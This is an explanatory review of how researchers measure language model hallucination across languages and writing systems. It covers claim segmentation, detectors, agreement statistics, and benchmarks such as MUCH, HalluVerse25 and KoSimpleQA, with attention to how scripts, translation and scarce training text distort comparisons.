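# Measuring the factual accuracy of language models across languages and scripts

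## How factual accuracy is measured, and what changes with the writing system

A language model writes text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text before it. The resulting text is fluent, but some of it is false. Researchers use the word hallucination for fluent output that is false or that lacks support in the source it should be based on. They estimate how often it occurs by asking a model questions and checking its answers. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) points out that most of this work has dealt with English. A model may score lower in Hindi than in English because it is less accurate in Hindi, because the test works less well in Hindi, or both.

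### From a false answer to a score

*MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, a fixed set of test items, in four European languages. Its labelling instructions give the example of a model that is asked "Who was the first Carolingian king?" and replies "The first Carolingian king was Clovis." This is false, because Pepin the Short became the first Carolingian king in 751, 240 years after Clovis died. The answer is still plausible, because Clovis was a Frankish king and founded the earlier Merovingian dynasty.

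To measure errors like this one, someone first writes a question with a definite answer, usually a name, a place or a figure. After the model answers, a person or a program divides the answer into claims, which are parts that a checker can judge true or false separately. One simple rule starts a new part at each function word, which here gives "The first Carolingian king" and "was Clovis". The checker looks up the Wikipedia page on the subject, finds that the first king was Pepin, and labels the claims. Dentan and colleagues tell their labellers to mark only the false part "incorrect", not the wording around it, so here only "was Clovis" gets that label.

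The last step is to count errors, and the resulting rate depends heavily on the unit. The error rate in this example is 100% if the unit is the answer, because the only answer contains an error. It is 50% by claim and about 16% by character, since "Clovis" takes up 6 of the sentence's 38 characters. All three are legitimate rates for the same mistake, and published studies use all three units, so figures from different studies are rarely comparable.

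### True, or supported by the page

Checking an answer about Clovis against an encyclopedia tests both its factuality, which is its agreement with the facts of the world, and its faithfulness, which is its agreement with a given text. The two usually go together. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates faithfulness with an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary claiming that the agency rejected the vaccine is unfaithful, and a reader can see this from the article alone.

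An answer can be true but unfaithful to the text it should draw on, or the reverse. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a user asks where the Games took place according to the document, "Paris" is true but unfaithful. Bang and colleagues also describe a model whose training text ends in September 2023. Asked for the latest Summer Olympics, it names the Tokyo Games of 2021, which is false after the Paris Games but consistent with its training text. They do not count this answer as a hallucination, because they reserve the word for output that conflicts with the training text or the user's input. They argue, partly on practical grounds, that facts about the world can be hard to settle and that a model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, without knowing any more facts. One difficulty with their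 definition is that outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training text, and Bang and colleagues themselves have to assume that it includes Wikipedia. Many other researchers, including Obaid ul Islam and colleagues, use the word for both false and unfaithful output.

Many multilingual tests measure only whether a given Wikipedia page supports an answer, which is different from whether the answer is true. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi, 2024) compared model-written biographies with Wikipedia pages. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), a competition in 14 languages also called Mu-SHROOM, defined hallucination as content that a provided reference does not support. Its annotators could open other Wikipedia articles but no other sources.

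Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Halluverse-M^3*, put the same idea in symbols. Let P(y) be the set of elementary statements in an answer y, and P(y\*) the set in the reference text y\*. The answer is consistent with the reference if

P(y) ⊆ P(y\*),

that is, if every statement in the answer also occurs in the reference. A single statement outside that set makes the answer a hallucination. "Clovis was the first Carolingian king" fails, as it should. But suppose the reference says only that Pepin was the first Carolingian king, and the model adds that his father was Charles Martel. The addition is true, and by this definition it is still a hallucination. Conversely, if the reference contains a mistake, an answer that repeats the mistake passes. A short page supports fewer true statements than a long one, so the length of a language's Wikipedia pages can move its score even when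 the model's answers are equally good.

### Tools and measures

A token is the piece of text, from a byte to a whole word, that a model reads or writes as one unit. A detector is a program that marks claims, or spans (continuous stretches of characters), as likely hallucinations. Researchers build detectors in several ways:

- A model judge is a language model that a researcher prompts to grade another model's answer, often with a Wikipedia page beside it.
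- An uncertainty method relies on the probabilities that the answering model gave to its own tokens, and flags "Clovis" if other names were almost as likely at that point. It needs no reference page, but it misses falsehoods to which the model gave a high probability.
- An inference model is a classifier that takes two texts and sorts the second as following from the first, contradicting it or neutral to it. Given "Pepin was the first Carolingian king", it should class the Clovis sentence as a contradiction.

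To test a detector, researchers need answers whose errors they already know. The labels marking these errors are called gold if people made them and silver if a model did. Gold labels take time and money to make, and they are scarcest for the languages with the fewest resources. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues collected gold labels for five widely used languages and relied on silver labels for 25 more.

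Precision is the share of a detector's flags that point to real errors, and recall is the share of real errors that it flags. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are false, and a detector flags 25 claims, 15 of them correctly. Its precision is 15/25, or 60%, and its recall is 15/20, or 75%. Anyone who knows both figures can correct the raw count: 25 × 0.60 / 0.75 = 20, the true number of false claims. The correction depends on the two figures being accurate, so if a researcher measures them on English and applies them to Thai, where the detector may behave quite differently, the corrected rate can be badly off. *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, lists precision and recall among the field's standard measures. It also warns that token-level scores depend on how a given model splits text into tokens, which makes it hard to compare models directly.

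Many detectors give each claim a suspicion score, and the user chooses the threshold above which a claim is flagged. ROC-AUC summarizes a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen false claim gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. If p_o is the observed share of agreement and p_e the share to expect by chance, then

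κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Two people who each call 40% of claims false would agree on 52% of them by chance (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6). If they agree on 90%, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.79. Two people who labelled the same 511 claims for Dentan and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.797, using simple true-or-false labels and with access to Wikipedia. People disagree about some claims even under good conditions, which limits how precise any score can be.

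### What differs between writing systems

Several of these steps depend on conventions of the Latin script that other scripts do not share. The most basic is the space between words, which English software uses to find words but Chinese, Japanese and Thai writers leave out. In Chinese, the Clovis sentence has 16 characters, including the full stop, and no spaces: 加洛林王朝的第一位国王是克洛维。 To mark the name 克洛维 as the wrong word, a program must first work out that a name begins after 是 ("was"). Single characters give little help, because Chinese writes foreign names by their sound and 洛 also occurs in the word for "Carolingian".

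Arabic has spaces between words, but it attaches some short words to the next one. "And" is the single letter و, so "Clovis" is كلوفيس and "and Clovis" is وكلوفيس, which a computer treats as a different word. Removing every initial و would not solve this, because some names, such as Washington (واشنطن), begin with that letter. If only the name in "and Clovis" is wrong, the error starts partway through the written word.

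Punctuation and digits also vary. A Hindi sentence normally ends with a vertical stroke, the danda (।), and an Urdu one with a dash-like full stop (۔). A program that splits text at Latin full stops may therefore treat a whole Hindi paragraph as one sentence. The year of Pepin's accession can appear as 751, as ७५१ in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, or as ٧٥١ in the digits common in Arabic text. A checker that compares character strings will not match these forms unless it is programmed to convert the digits.

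Even characters can be hard to count. In Devanagari, a consonant sign includes a vowel, and writers add other signs to change or remove it. *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script* (Roark, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "skri" in the Hindi word for Sanskrit, which readers see as one combined shape but computers store as four characters. A score that counts wrong characters will treat that shape as four characters.

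In any script, a name can have more than one spelling. English books, for example, use both Pepin and Pippin. Names vary more between scripts, because writers render their sounds differently. Newspapers in mainland China write Obama as 奥巴马, those in Taiwan as 歐巴馬, and both are correct. South Asian languages have no commonly used standard for spelling in Latin letters. Roark and colleagues cite comments on a single blog entry in which one Hindi word appears as *bhrastachar*, *bhrashtachar*, *barashtachaar* and *bharastachar*. When they asked native speakers to write words in Latin letters, they collected on average 1.8 spellings per word for Hindi and 4.2 for Urdu. A test that accepts only one spelling will mark correct answers as errors, more often in some languages than in others.

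### Script, language and amount of text

Hindi and English differ in at least their script, their grammar and vocabulary, and the amount of text available for training a model, so a lower score in Hindi does not by itself show that Devanagari is the obstacle. These differences often occur together, but not always. Hindi and Marathi are different languages in the same script, while Punjabi is one language with two scripts, Gurmukhi and the Perso-Arabic Shahmukhi. Turkish and Uyghur are related, but Turkish uses Latin letters and Uyghur mostly Arabic ones. Urdu and Sindhi share the Perso-Arabic script, but the training set that Roark and colleagues drew from Wikipedia in 2019 had about 507,000 sentences of Urdu and 78,000 of Sindhi.

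Simple comparisons between languages can mislead because both the script and the amount of training text may differ. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) tested five models in English, Danish, German and Icelandic and found consistently higher hallucination rates in Icelandic. An unfamiliar alphabet cannot explain that result, because Icelandic uses the Latin script, but models do have far less Icelandic than English text to learn from. Chinese is the opposite case, with a non-Latin script and an enormous supply of text. It should have more errors than Icelandic if script is the main cause, and fewer if the amount of text is.

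Script may still have an effect of its own. *Scripts Through Time* (Jayakumar, Halder and Dabre, 2026), a survey of conversion between scripts, describes a "script barrier" in which models transfer less of what they learn between languages with different scripts, even related ones, because the texts share few strings. This concerns how models learn language in general and does not by itself show that they state more falsehoods.

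Asking the same question in the same language but in two scripts, such as Hindi in Devanagari and in Latin letters, only partly isolates the effect of script. Much of the Hindi that people write in Latin letters is in private messages, which seldom become available as training text, so the amount of training text changes along with the script. The experiment is even harder in Chinese, because many characters share a sound and a phonetic spelling in Latin letters loses distinctions of meaning that the characters make.

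### Conflicting results

Studies of the gap between languages differ in the size and even the direction they report. Chataigner and colleagues found that hallucination rates varied across 19 languages, especially between those with much text and those with little. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues studied 30 languages and, after adjusting for answer length, found no apparent link between a language's hallucination rate and the amount of text it has online.

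Results on error detection conflict more sharply. In two datasets from overlapping teams, language models received a correct text and an altered version and had to name the kind of error in the altered one. In *HalluVerse25* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin, 2025), most models did better in Arabic than in English. Microsoft's Phi-4 was right 69.4% of the time in Arabic and 65.9% in English. The order was reversed a year later in the question-answering half of Halluverse-M^3, where Phi-4 scored 74.0% in Arabic and 77.9% in English. The source of the Arabic texts may explain part of the reversal. The earlier sentences came from Arabic Wikipedia, while the later ones were machine translations from English that native speakers had checked, which might favour English. But the datasets also differ in subject and in the form of the texts, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the source.

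All 14 models that Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues tested did best in English and worst in Hindi. GPT-4o, the most accurate of them, scored 88.6% on question answering in English and 81.2% in Hindi. However, in the Mu-SHROOM competition of Vázquez and colleagues, where detectors had to mark the wrong words in an answer, the average detector score was second-highest in Hindi and eleventh-highest in English, out of 14 languages.

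## Producing test questions in many languages

The conflicting results for Hindi come from tests that differ in their source text as well as their tasks. Halluverse-M^3 used machine translation, while Mu-SHROOM used questions that its organisers wrote by hand. Researchers can build a multilingual test by translating an English set, writing new questions in each language, generating questions from each language's Wikipedia, or inserting errors into correct text. Each method keeps some things equal across languages but not others, which affects how far the scores can be compared.

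### Translating an English set

Translating a test question doesn't change its correct answer. If a model correctly gives 751 as the year Pepin became king when asked in English, but gives another year in Hindi, the difference must come from the language or from the wording of the question.

Translation can make a clear question ambiguous. Turkish has one pronoun, *o*, for both "he" and "she", so an English question about Marie and Pierre Curie that ends "when did she die?" becomes unclear in Turkish. Translation can also force a choice that the English left open. Hindi has separate words for a father's elder brother, ताऊ (*tau*), and his younger brother, चाचा (*chacha*). A question that calls Napoleon I the uncle of Napoleon III needs *tau*, because Napoleon I was the elder brother of Napoleon III's father. A translator who picks the more familiar *chacha* gives the question a false premise.

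Templates can also introduce grammatical errors. To produce thousands of questions quickly, researchers often write one sentence with a gap and fill it from a list of names. This works in English, where a country's name keeps the same form after "the capital of". In Russian the name needs a case ending, so "France" is Франция but "the capital of France" is столица Франции. A template that inserts the dictionary form produces an ungrammatical question, and if the model answers incorrectly because of the grammar, the test counts the error as missing knowledge.

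Such faults can affect the results. *J-tau* (2026) is a Japanese version of an English test in which one model works as a customer-service agent and another plays the customer. It reports that machine translation alone increased the number of failures caused by the test itself. The developers replaced names to suit Japan, had people review the tasks, and repaired tasks that were already invalid in English, which a plain translation would have copied.

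*BHRAM-IL* (Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues, 2025) used translation to cover Hindi, Marathi, Gujarati and Odia, which are written in three scripts. A model wrote short English questions from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, and the team added other material such as mathematics and logic problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated most of the set, which has 36,047 questions, counting each language version separately. Bilingual reviewers checked about 10% of them.

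The team ran 14 open models on 10,265 of the questions. The models did best in English, and slightly better in Hindi and Gujarati than in Marathi and Odia. Script does not explain that order, because Hindi shares Devanagari with Marathi but not with Gujarati. The size of the gap depended on the type of question. In mathematics, the average score was about 0.23 out of 1 in every language. On questions with a built-in mistake, such as "Who is the Prime Minister of Gujarat?" (Indian states have chief ministers), the average was 0.57 in English and about 0.38 in the Indian languages. Translation may account for some of this gap, because nobody checked most of the translations, and a translator that corrects the job title removes the mistake the model is supposed to notice.

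One task in BHRAM-IL, finding names in a sentence, used different sentences in each language. Scores were highest in Odia (0.55) and lowest in Hindi (0.36), but the Hindi sentences may have been harder.

A translated test set also keeps the topics its original writers chose. *Evaluating Arabic Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists two Arabic exam sets. One has 14,079 questions that people translated from MMLU, an English set covering 57 subjects. The other, ArabicMMLU, has 14,575 questions from school and university exams in Arab countries. A model can do well on the translated set without knowing much of what Arab schools teach about their region.

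### Writing questions in each language

For *KoSimpleQA*, Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) recruited people on two Korean crowdsourcing platforms to write 938 questions about Korea, each with one short answer. An example is "Who is the person on the 50,000 won bill?" The writers recorded their sources and used only facts that were settled by the end of 2023. A question qualified only if at least one of four strong commercial models got it wrong.

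The best open model that Ko and colleagues tested, HCX SEED-14B, answered 31.6% of the Korean questions correctly. It comes from Naver, the Korean company where most of the team works. On SimpleQA, the English set that inspired theirs, Meta's Llama 3.1-70B ranked first and HCX SEED-14B eighth. On the Korean questions, HCX SEED-14B ranked first and Llama sixth. The team reports a similar change in rankings for Chinese SimpleQA (2024), where Chinese models often beat the leading global ones.

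The team translated their questions into English to separate the effect of the subject matter from that of the language. HCX SEED-14B got only 8.5% right in English, largely because it declined to answer 44.9% of the questions, compared with 6.1% in Korean. When it reasoned step by step first, it declined almost none and got 15.3% right. Qwen 3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, by contrast, improved from 10.5% in Korean to 14.5% in English. It could recall some facts about Korea better in English.

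Native questions cover what speakers of a language are likely to ask, but their scores are hard to compare across languages. A score of 31.6% on both KoSimpleQA and SimpleQA would not mean equal ability in the two languages, because nobody has shown that the two sets are equally hard. Filtering also affects difficulty. SimpleQA replaced questions that four OpenAI models consistently answered correctly, whereas KoSimpleQA used four models from four companies and a different rule. If the filtering models are weak in a language, they get some easy questions wrong, so those questions stay in and make the set easier.

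The answer format can also differ. *FrameBench* (2026) describes JamC-QA (2026), a Japanese set of four-choice questions about local culture, customs and law. Random guessing would get about 25% of them right, and there is no "I don't know" option.

GeoFact-X, the question set in *Learn Globally, Speak Locally* (2025), is a compromise between native and translated questions. A language model wrote questions about particular countries in English, Hindi, Japanese, Swahili and Thai at once, and listed every acceptable form of the answer in each language. Native or highly proficient speakers reviewed the test items. Listing the variants reduces the risk of marking a correct name wrong because of its spelling. The questions still depend on the information the model has about each country.

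### Generating questions from Wikipedia

People who write test questions already rely heavily on Wikipedia. Bang and colleagues report that Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. Having a model write the questions from Wikipedia pages saves most of the labour.

In *AraDynFact*, Iacobacci, Altam and colleagues (2026) produced Arabic test questions from almost 60,000 Arabic Wikipedia articles on the Middle East. The model Qwen3-235B extracted 10 million small facts from the articles, rewrote each one so that it made sense by itself, then turned the facts into about 340,000 questions. The team used 13,064 of these to test 17 models. Accuracy was mostly between 20% and 45%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was among the best. Models built for Arabic generally beat general models of similar size, but larger general models beat both.

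Qwen3-235B also graded the answers, so a fact that it misread would produce a bad question and then a wrong grade. Iacobacci and colleagues support the method by showing that larger Qwen3 models score higher and that the ranking of models agrees well with established Arabic tests. These checks support the ranking more than the exact percentages. The difficulty labels also look unreliable, because gpt-oss-120b scored 37% on explanation questions labelled easy and 41% on those labelled hard.

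Difficulty matters even more when researchers use one method to produce questions in many languages. *MultiWikiQA* (2025) provides Wikipedia passages in more than 300 languages, with questions whose answers appear word for word in the passage. Its F1 score measures the overlap between a model's answer and the expected one. A base model from the French company Mistral scored 74.1% in French and 53.9% in North Frisian, both in Latin script. The model probably reads North Frisian less well, but the questions may also be worse, because a language model wrote them in a language with little available text. Researchers cannot tell from the scores alone how much each cause contributes to the gap.

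Wikipedia can at least help match subjects across languages. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) presents KoLasSimpleQA, a question set covering nine languages. For each language, its developers sampled 400 subjects with pages in many languages and 400 with a page in that language only. Researchers can compare languages on the widely known subjects and look at the local ones separately. Ko and colleagues object that the set has few questions per language, is filtered less strictly for difficulty than SimpleQA, and is not public.

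### Inserting errors into correct text

The cheapest way to get text with known errors for testing a detector is to have a language model insert mistakes into correct sentences and record what it changed.

For HalluVerse25, Abdaljalil and colleagues selected 500 people from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. They kept people whose pages had at least 20 sentences, which left 324 in English, 260 in Turkish and 214 in Arabic. GPT-4 picked five factual sentences per page and inserted one error in each: a wrong name or date, a wrong relation (such as "after" for "during"), or an invented statement. Two native speakers per language checked the results, leaving 1,310 English, 978 Turkish and 828 Arabic sentences.

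Because the sentences came from different pages, the mix of errors also differed between languages, which explains much of the models' surprising advantage in Arabic. Invented statements were the hardest to classify, and GPT-4o's published error counts imply that they make up about 39% of the English set and 36% of the Arabic set. Wrong names and dates, which GPT-4o classified almost perfectly, make up 42% of the English set and 51% of the Arabic set. If the Arabic set had the English mix, GPT-4o's advantage in Arabic would shrink from 2.0 percentage points to 0.6, and Phi-4's from 3.6 to 1.5.

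Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Halluverse-M3*, started from the same content in every language. They translated English answers and dialogue summaries into Arabic, Hindi and Turkish, native speakers discarded poor translations, and GPT-4o then inserted errors. On question answering, GPT-4o was right 85.1% of the time in Arabic and 84.6% in Turkish, between its scores for English and Hindi. All 14 models did slightly better in Arabic than in Turkish, although Turkish uses the Latin script. GPT-4o may have had an advantage overall because it had inserted the errors itself.

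Even this set did not stay fully parallel. Inserted errors, especially wrong relations, often broke the grammar of Hindi and Turkish sentences, and the team excluded those sentences. The mix of errors cannot explain why Hindi came last, because GPT-4o's question-answering accuracy was 6.5 to 7.7 points lower in Hindi than in English within each kind of error.

Inserted errors may also differ from the ones that models make on their own. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) includes a study of 245 false answers that models gave to Japanese questions. Many replaced one name with another of the same type, such as Shinzo Abe with a different former prime minister. Inserted name errors look much like these, but invented statements can be far cruder. In one edited sentence in HalluVerse25, a contemporary of Muhammad wins a Nobel Prize for Physics. A detector that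 catches an error like this might still miss one where a prime minister's name is replaced with another's.

The form of a false answer can also reveal that it is false. For *BenHalluEval*, Adib, Sani and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 Bengali questions that three models had all failed to answer and used GPT-5.4 to write four false answers to each. The full set, which also includes summaries and mathematics problems, has 12,000 false items and 4,000 correct ones. Seven models judged whether each item was hallucinated. Each model's score is the average of two error rates: the share of correct items it flags and the share of false items it misses. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gives the same verdict scores 50%.

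On the Bengali questions, where lower scores are better, GPT-4.1 mini did best with 15.6%, followed by the Bengali model TigerLLM-9B with 28.3%. Mistral-nemo-12B did worst with 53.8% because it flagged 88% of the correct answers. Summaries were easier, with scores from 7.7% to 40.2%.

Adib and colleagues then rewrote the questions in the mixture of Bengali and English that many people type in Latin letters. Three models improved sharply. The team suggests that Latin letters bring the input closer to English, the language these models handle best. However, the correct answers stayed in Bengali script, while GPT-5.4 wrote the new false answers in Latin letters. A model could therefore have told many of the correct answers from the false ones by script alone.

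| Model | Correct answers flagged, Bengali questions | Correct answers flagged, mixed questions | False answers missed, Bengali questions | False answers missed, mixed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27.9% | 17.4% | 65.8% | 30.6% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 16.4% | 19.8% | 78.5% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 48.0% | 40.1% | 29.2% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.9% | 24.0% | 17.2% | 19.8% |

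The team attributes the improvement mainly to fewer false alarms, but according to the figures, most of it came from catching more false answers. This would be expected if the models could tell from an answer's script whether it was true or false. GPT-4.1 mini, however, got worse on both measures. A fair comparison would need true and false answers in the same script.

### Coverage and cost

Writing a false answer takes little work, while checking a detector against human judgement takes a lot, so studies cover fewer languages at each step. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Freja Thoresen and Dan Saattrup Smart started from the 306 languages of MultiWikiQA and used GPT-5-mini to turn correct answers into false ones, mostly by subtly changing facts, dates and numbers. They covered 215 languages before resources ran short. They then trained detectors for 30 European languages and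 reported hallucination rates for only four, all written in Latin script.

The reported rates also depend on how well the detectors work. The detector flagged at least one error in 60% of the Icelandic answers and 7% of the English answers from Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 19% and 3%. Thoresen and Smart give the detector's accuracy only for Danish and German, and warn that it may raise more false alarms in languages with less text. Some of the errors flagged in Icelandic may therefore be false alarms.

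Language models can still do poorly in a language with little text, even when its script is familiar. *Multi-Hall-SA* (Ralethe and Buys, 2026) tests isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi and Sesotho, four South African languages written in Latin script. Its facts come from the South African government's services website, which publishes professional translations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet extracted facts that appeared on both the English and the translated page, then created false statements by making the same change in both languages, such as moving an office from Pretoria to Durban. Each language has 1,750 true and 1,750 false statements. Native speakers checked a sample and found that 96.3% of the false statements had identical changes in the two languages.

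Four open models had to identify the false statements. Google's Gemma 3 reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 86.4% in English, 78.1% in isiXhosa, 75.1% in isiZulu, 73.2% in Sesotho and 71.3% in Sepedi. Averaged over the four models, the gap to English ranged from about 9 points for isiXhosa to 16 for Sepedi. In the South African languages, the models missed 21.7% of the false statements they had identified in English, but wrongly flagged only 4.7% of the true statements they had accepted in English.

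Ralethe and Buys then gave the models up to five relevant facts with each statement. By their published scores, the average gap to English fell from 12.6 points to 6.4, so much of the difficulty seems to be missing knowledge. The retrieval was close to ideal, and a working system would probably gain less. Models may struggle with a language such as Odia because of its separate script as well as a shortage of text.

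### Whether one answer can serve every language

Translated tests rely on the assumption that a correct answer stays correct in every language. That assumption is safe for the year of Pepin's accession but less safe for medical advice. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) describes two camps in medical research.

One view is that medicine rests on scientific evidence, which does not depend on the language of the question. A model that gives worse advice in Hindi than in English may harm Hindi speakers. Tests based on this view keep the original answers. MedExpQA, for example, translates a Spanish medical licensing exam and uses the Spanish doctors' answers in every language. The practical reason for this approach is often a shortage of medical test material in other languages.

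The other camp replies that good medical practice varies between places. Osteoporosis guidelines in the United States use a tool with about 10 variables to estimate fracture risk, while those in German-speaking countries use one with more than 50. A test that accepts only one answer to each question can penalise good local advice. In one study of a chatbot for women in India, a test built around American norms marked down dietary advice for not matching a list of fish sold in the United States.

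Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether they preferred the same answer in every language or answers adapted to the culture of the language. About 81% of anthropologists preferred adapted answers, while 61% of language-technology researchers and 54% of medical professionals preferred the same answer. Among medical professionals, 57% in the United States favoured adaptation, compared with 35% in Germany. Respondents had to choose between the two general positions, although someone could reasonably want the same answer about how a drug works and different answers about when to screen for cancer. Bui and colleagues found no medical benchmark that separates these two kinds of question.

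The language of a question also doesn't reliably show where the person asking it lives. A question in Spanish may come from Madrid, Oaxaca or Buenos Aires, where health systems differ. For factual tests, naming the place in the question removes much of the disagreement about the correct answer. "What number do you dial for an ambulance?" has different answers in Germany and the United States, but adding "in Germany" gives it the same answer in every language. If a question has to leave the place open, the test should accept each locally correct answer.

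## Dividing an answer into claims

If a model is asked what number to dial for an ambulance in Germany and replies "112", the checker has only one thing to judge. Longer answers often mix true and false statements, and rejecting a whole paragraph because of one wrong date discards the true ones. Judging each token separately doesn't work well either. Dentan and colleagues give the example of an answer with a wrong price, $1,699, which takes four tokens: "$", "1", "," and "699". A correct price could also contain a dollar sign and a comma, so it is arbitrary whether to count those tokens as mistakes. Dividing the answer into claims avoids both problems, because a claim is long enough to be true or false but short enough to separate a mistake from the correct text around it.

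### People, models and rules

People can divide answers sensibly in any language they know, but they are too slow for a service that has to check answers while users read them.

A language model can divide the answer instead. In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues used GPT-4 to divide model-written biographies into short statements. A model would typically extract "Clovis was the first Carolingian king" from the Clovis answer, and a checker can look up that statement without seeing the rest.

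Dentan and colleagues have three objections to this method. First, a model may divide the same text differently the next time, and some papers don't report which version of the model they used. Second, writing out all the claims takes at least as much computing as writing the answer did. Third, a program has to trace each claim back to the tokens of the original answer, because uncertainty methods need the probabilities of those tokens, not those of a paraphrase. For biographies by the model Vicuna 13B, Fadeeva and colleagues could not match about 5% of the claims to the text, either because the dividing model gave no response or because it used words that were not in the biography. They left these claims out of their test. A live checker that did the same would leave about one claim in 20 unchecked.

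The third option is a fixed rule. It always divides a text the same way, takes almost no computation, and keeps the original wording. However, it produces fragments such as "was Clovis", which nobody can judge without reading the words before them.

### The MUCH segmenter

Dentan and colleagues wrote a rule of this kind for MUCH, their benchmark in English, French, German and Spanish. Their program, which they call a segmenter, works in three steps:

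1. It splits the answer into words with a tool from NLTK, a Python library for processing text. The tool's source code, *Tokenizers* by Loper, Heilman and Aarsen, cuts text at white space and separates listed punctuation marks such as commas, question marks and brackets. It keeps "1,699" whole because a digit follows the comma. A full stop stays attached to the word before it, except at the very end of a text.
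2. It looks for punctuation marks and stopwords, which are very common grammatical words such as "the", "was" and "in". Each of these starts a new claim, but if several come in a row, only the first does. A word that ends in a full stop makes the next word start a new claim.
3. It assigns each token of the answer to a claim. If a token crosses a boundary, the whole token goes to the later claim.

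The program's documentation, *MUCH-segmenter* by Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, shows "No, Xining is the largest city in Qinghai." divided into "No, Xining", "is the largest city" and "in Qinghai." The word "the" doesn't start a claim because it follows another stopword. Segmenting all 101,917 tokens of the benchmark took six seconds, or 0.2% of the roughly 46 minutes the models took to write them.

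The third step can go wrong because different token sequences can spell the same text. For example, "hello" can consist of "he" and "llo" or of "hell" and "o". If a program converts a finished answer back into tokens, it may get a different sequence from the one the model generated, and then link a claim to the wrong probabilities. The documentation therefore tells users to supply the original tokens whenever they have them.

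The segmenter does not take the language of the text as an input, so it has to use the stopwords of all four languages together, which can cause errors. *War* is German for "was", so if it is on the German list, the English sentence "Clovis fought a civil war" becomes "Clovis fought", "a civil" and "war". Abbreviations can also cause errors. In "Pepin died at St. Denis", the full stop after "St" makes "Denis" a separate claim.

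### Labelling the claims

MUCH takes about 200 questions in each language from Mu-SHROOM. Four small open models answered each question twice, with a different randomness setting each time. The resulting 6,448 answers contain 34,145 claims.

People labelled about 350 claims per hour, so labelling the whole set by hand would have taken about 100 hours. Dentan and colleagues instead used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they gave relevant passages from Wikipedia, at a cost of about $50. Under the instructions, a claim counted as incorrect if any part of it was false or if the labeller could not verify it. A statement such as "I don't have that information" counted as correct. The team kept only the answers for which the two models agreed on every claim, which left 4,873 answers with 20,751 claims.

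Two people fluent in all four languages checked 200 of the remaining answers. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.922, compared with 0.797 on answers from before the filtering. Their agreement with the models' labels was lower but still high, at 0.821 and 0.848. Agreement between two models from the same company cannot reveal mistakes they share, so human checks matter even more in languages the models handle less well.

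The filtering also made the benchmark easier, because it removed long answers more often. According to the published totals, the discarded answers averaged about 8.5 claims and the others 4.3. This is expected, because the rule requires agreement on every claim. If two labellers disagree on 5% of claims, they will disagree on at least one claim in 19% of answers with four claims and in 34% of answers with eight. A language in which the segmenter produces more claims per answer would therefore lose more of its answers.

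The share of remaining answers with at least one false claim was 55.6% in English, 63.8% in French, 53.0% in Spanish and 69.1% in German. The choice of model mattered more than the language. Google's Gemma 3 4B made an error in 76.9% of its answers, and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B in 48.4%. Llama 3.2 3B had a much lower error rate in English (38.0%) than in Spanish (51.8%), while the other three models did better in Spanish.

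### How claim length affects a detector

The best detector that Dentan and colleagues tested on MUCH was claim-conditioned probability, or CCP, an uncertainty method by Fadeeva and colleagues. For each word, it considers the other words that the model was likely to write at that point. An inference model sorts these alternatives into those that keep the meaning, those that contradict it, and those that lead to a different kind of statement. CCP ignores the last group:

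CCP(word) = P(same meaning) / [P(same meaning) + P(contradiction)].

Suppose that after "The first Carolingian king was", a model gives "Clovis" a probability of 50%, "Pepin" 30%, and words such as "crowned" the remaining 20%. The CCP of "Clovis" is its share of the probability given to the two names, 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. To calculate a claim's uncertainty, the method multiplies the CCPs of its words, counting stopwords as 1, and subtracts the product from 1. The uncertainty of "was Clovis" is therefore 0.375.

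This multiplication makes longer claims look more doubtful. If every word has a CCP of 0.95, a claim with three such words gets an uncertainty of 0.14 and a claim with ten gets 0.40. A threshold that works for short English claims could flag far too many claims in a language where the segmenter produces longer ones.

CCP reached a ROC-AUC of 0.772 on MUCH, but computing it took 1.24 times as long as generating the answers. A much simpler measure, the spread of the probabilities over possible next tokens, reached 0.737 and added only 0.3% to the generation time. CCP worked better in English than in the other languages and was especially weak in Spanish. Dentan and colleagues attribute this to its inference model, which was optimised only for English.

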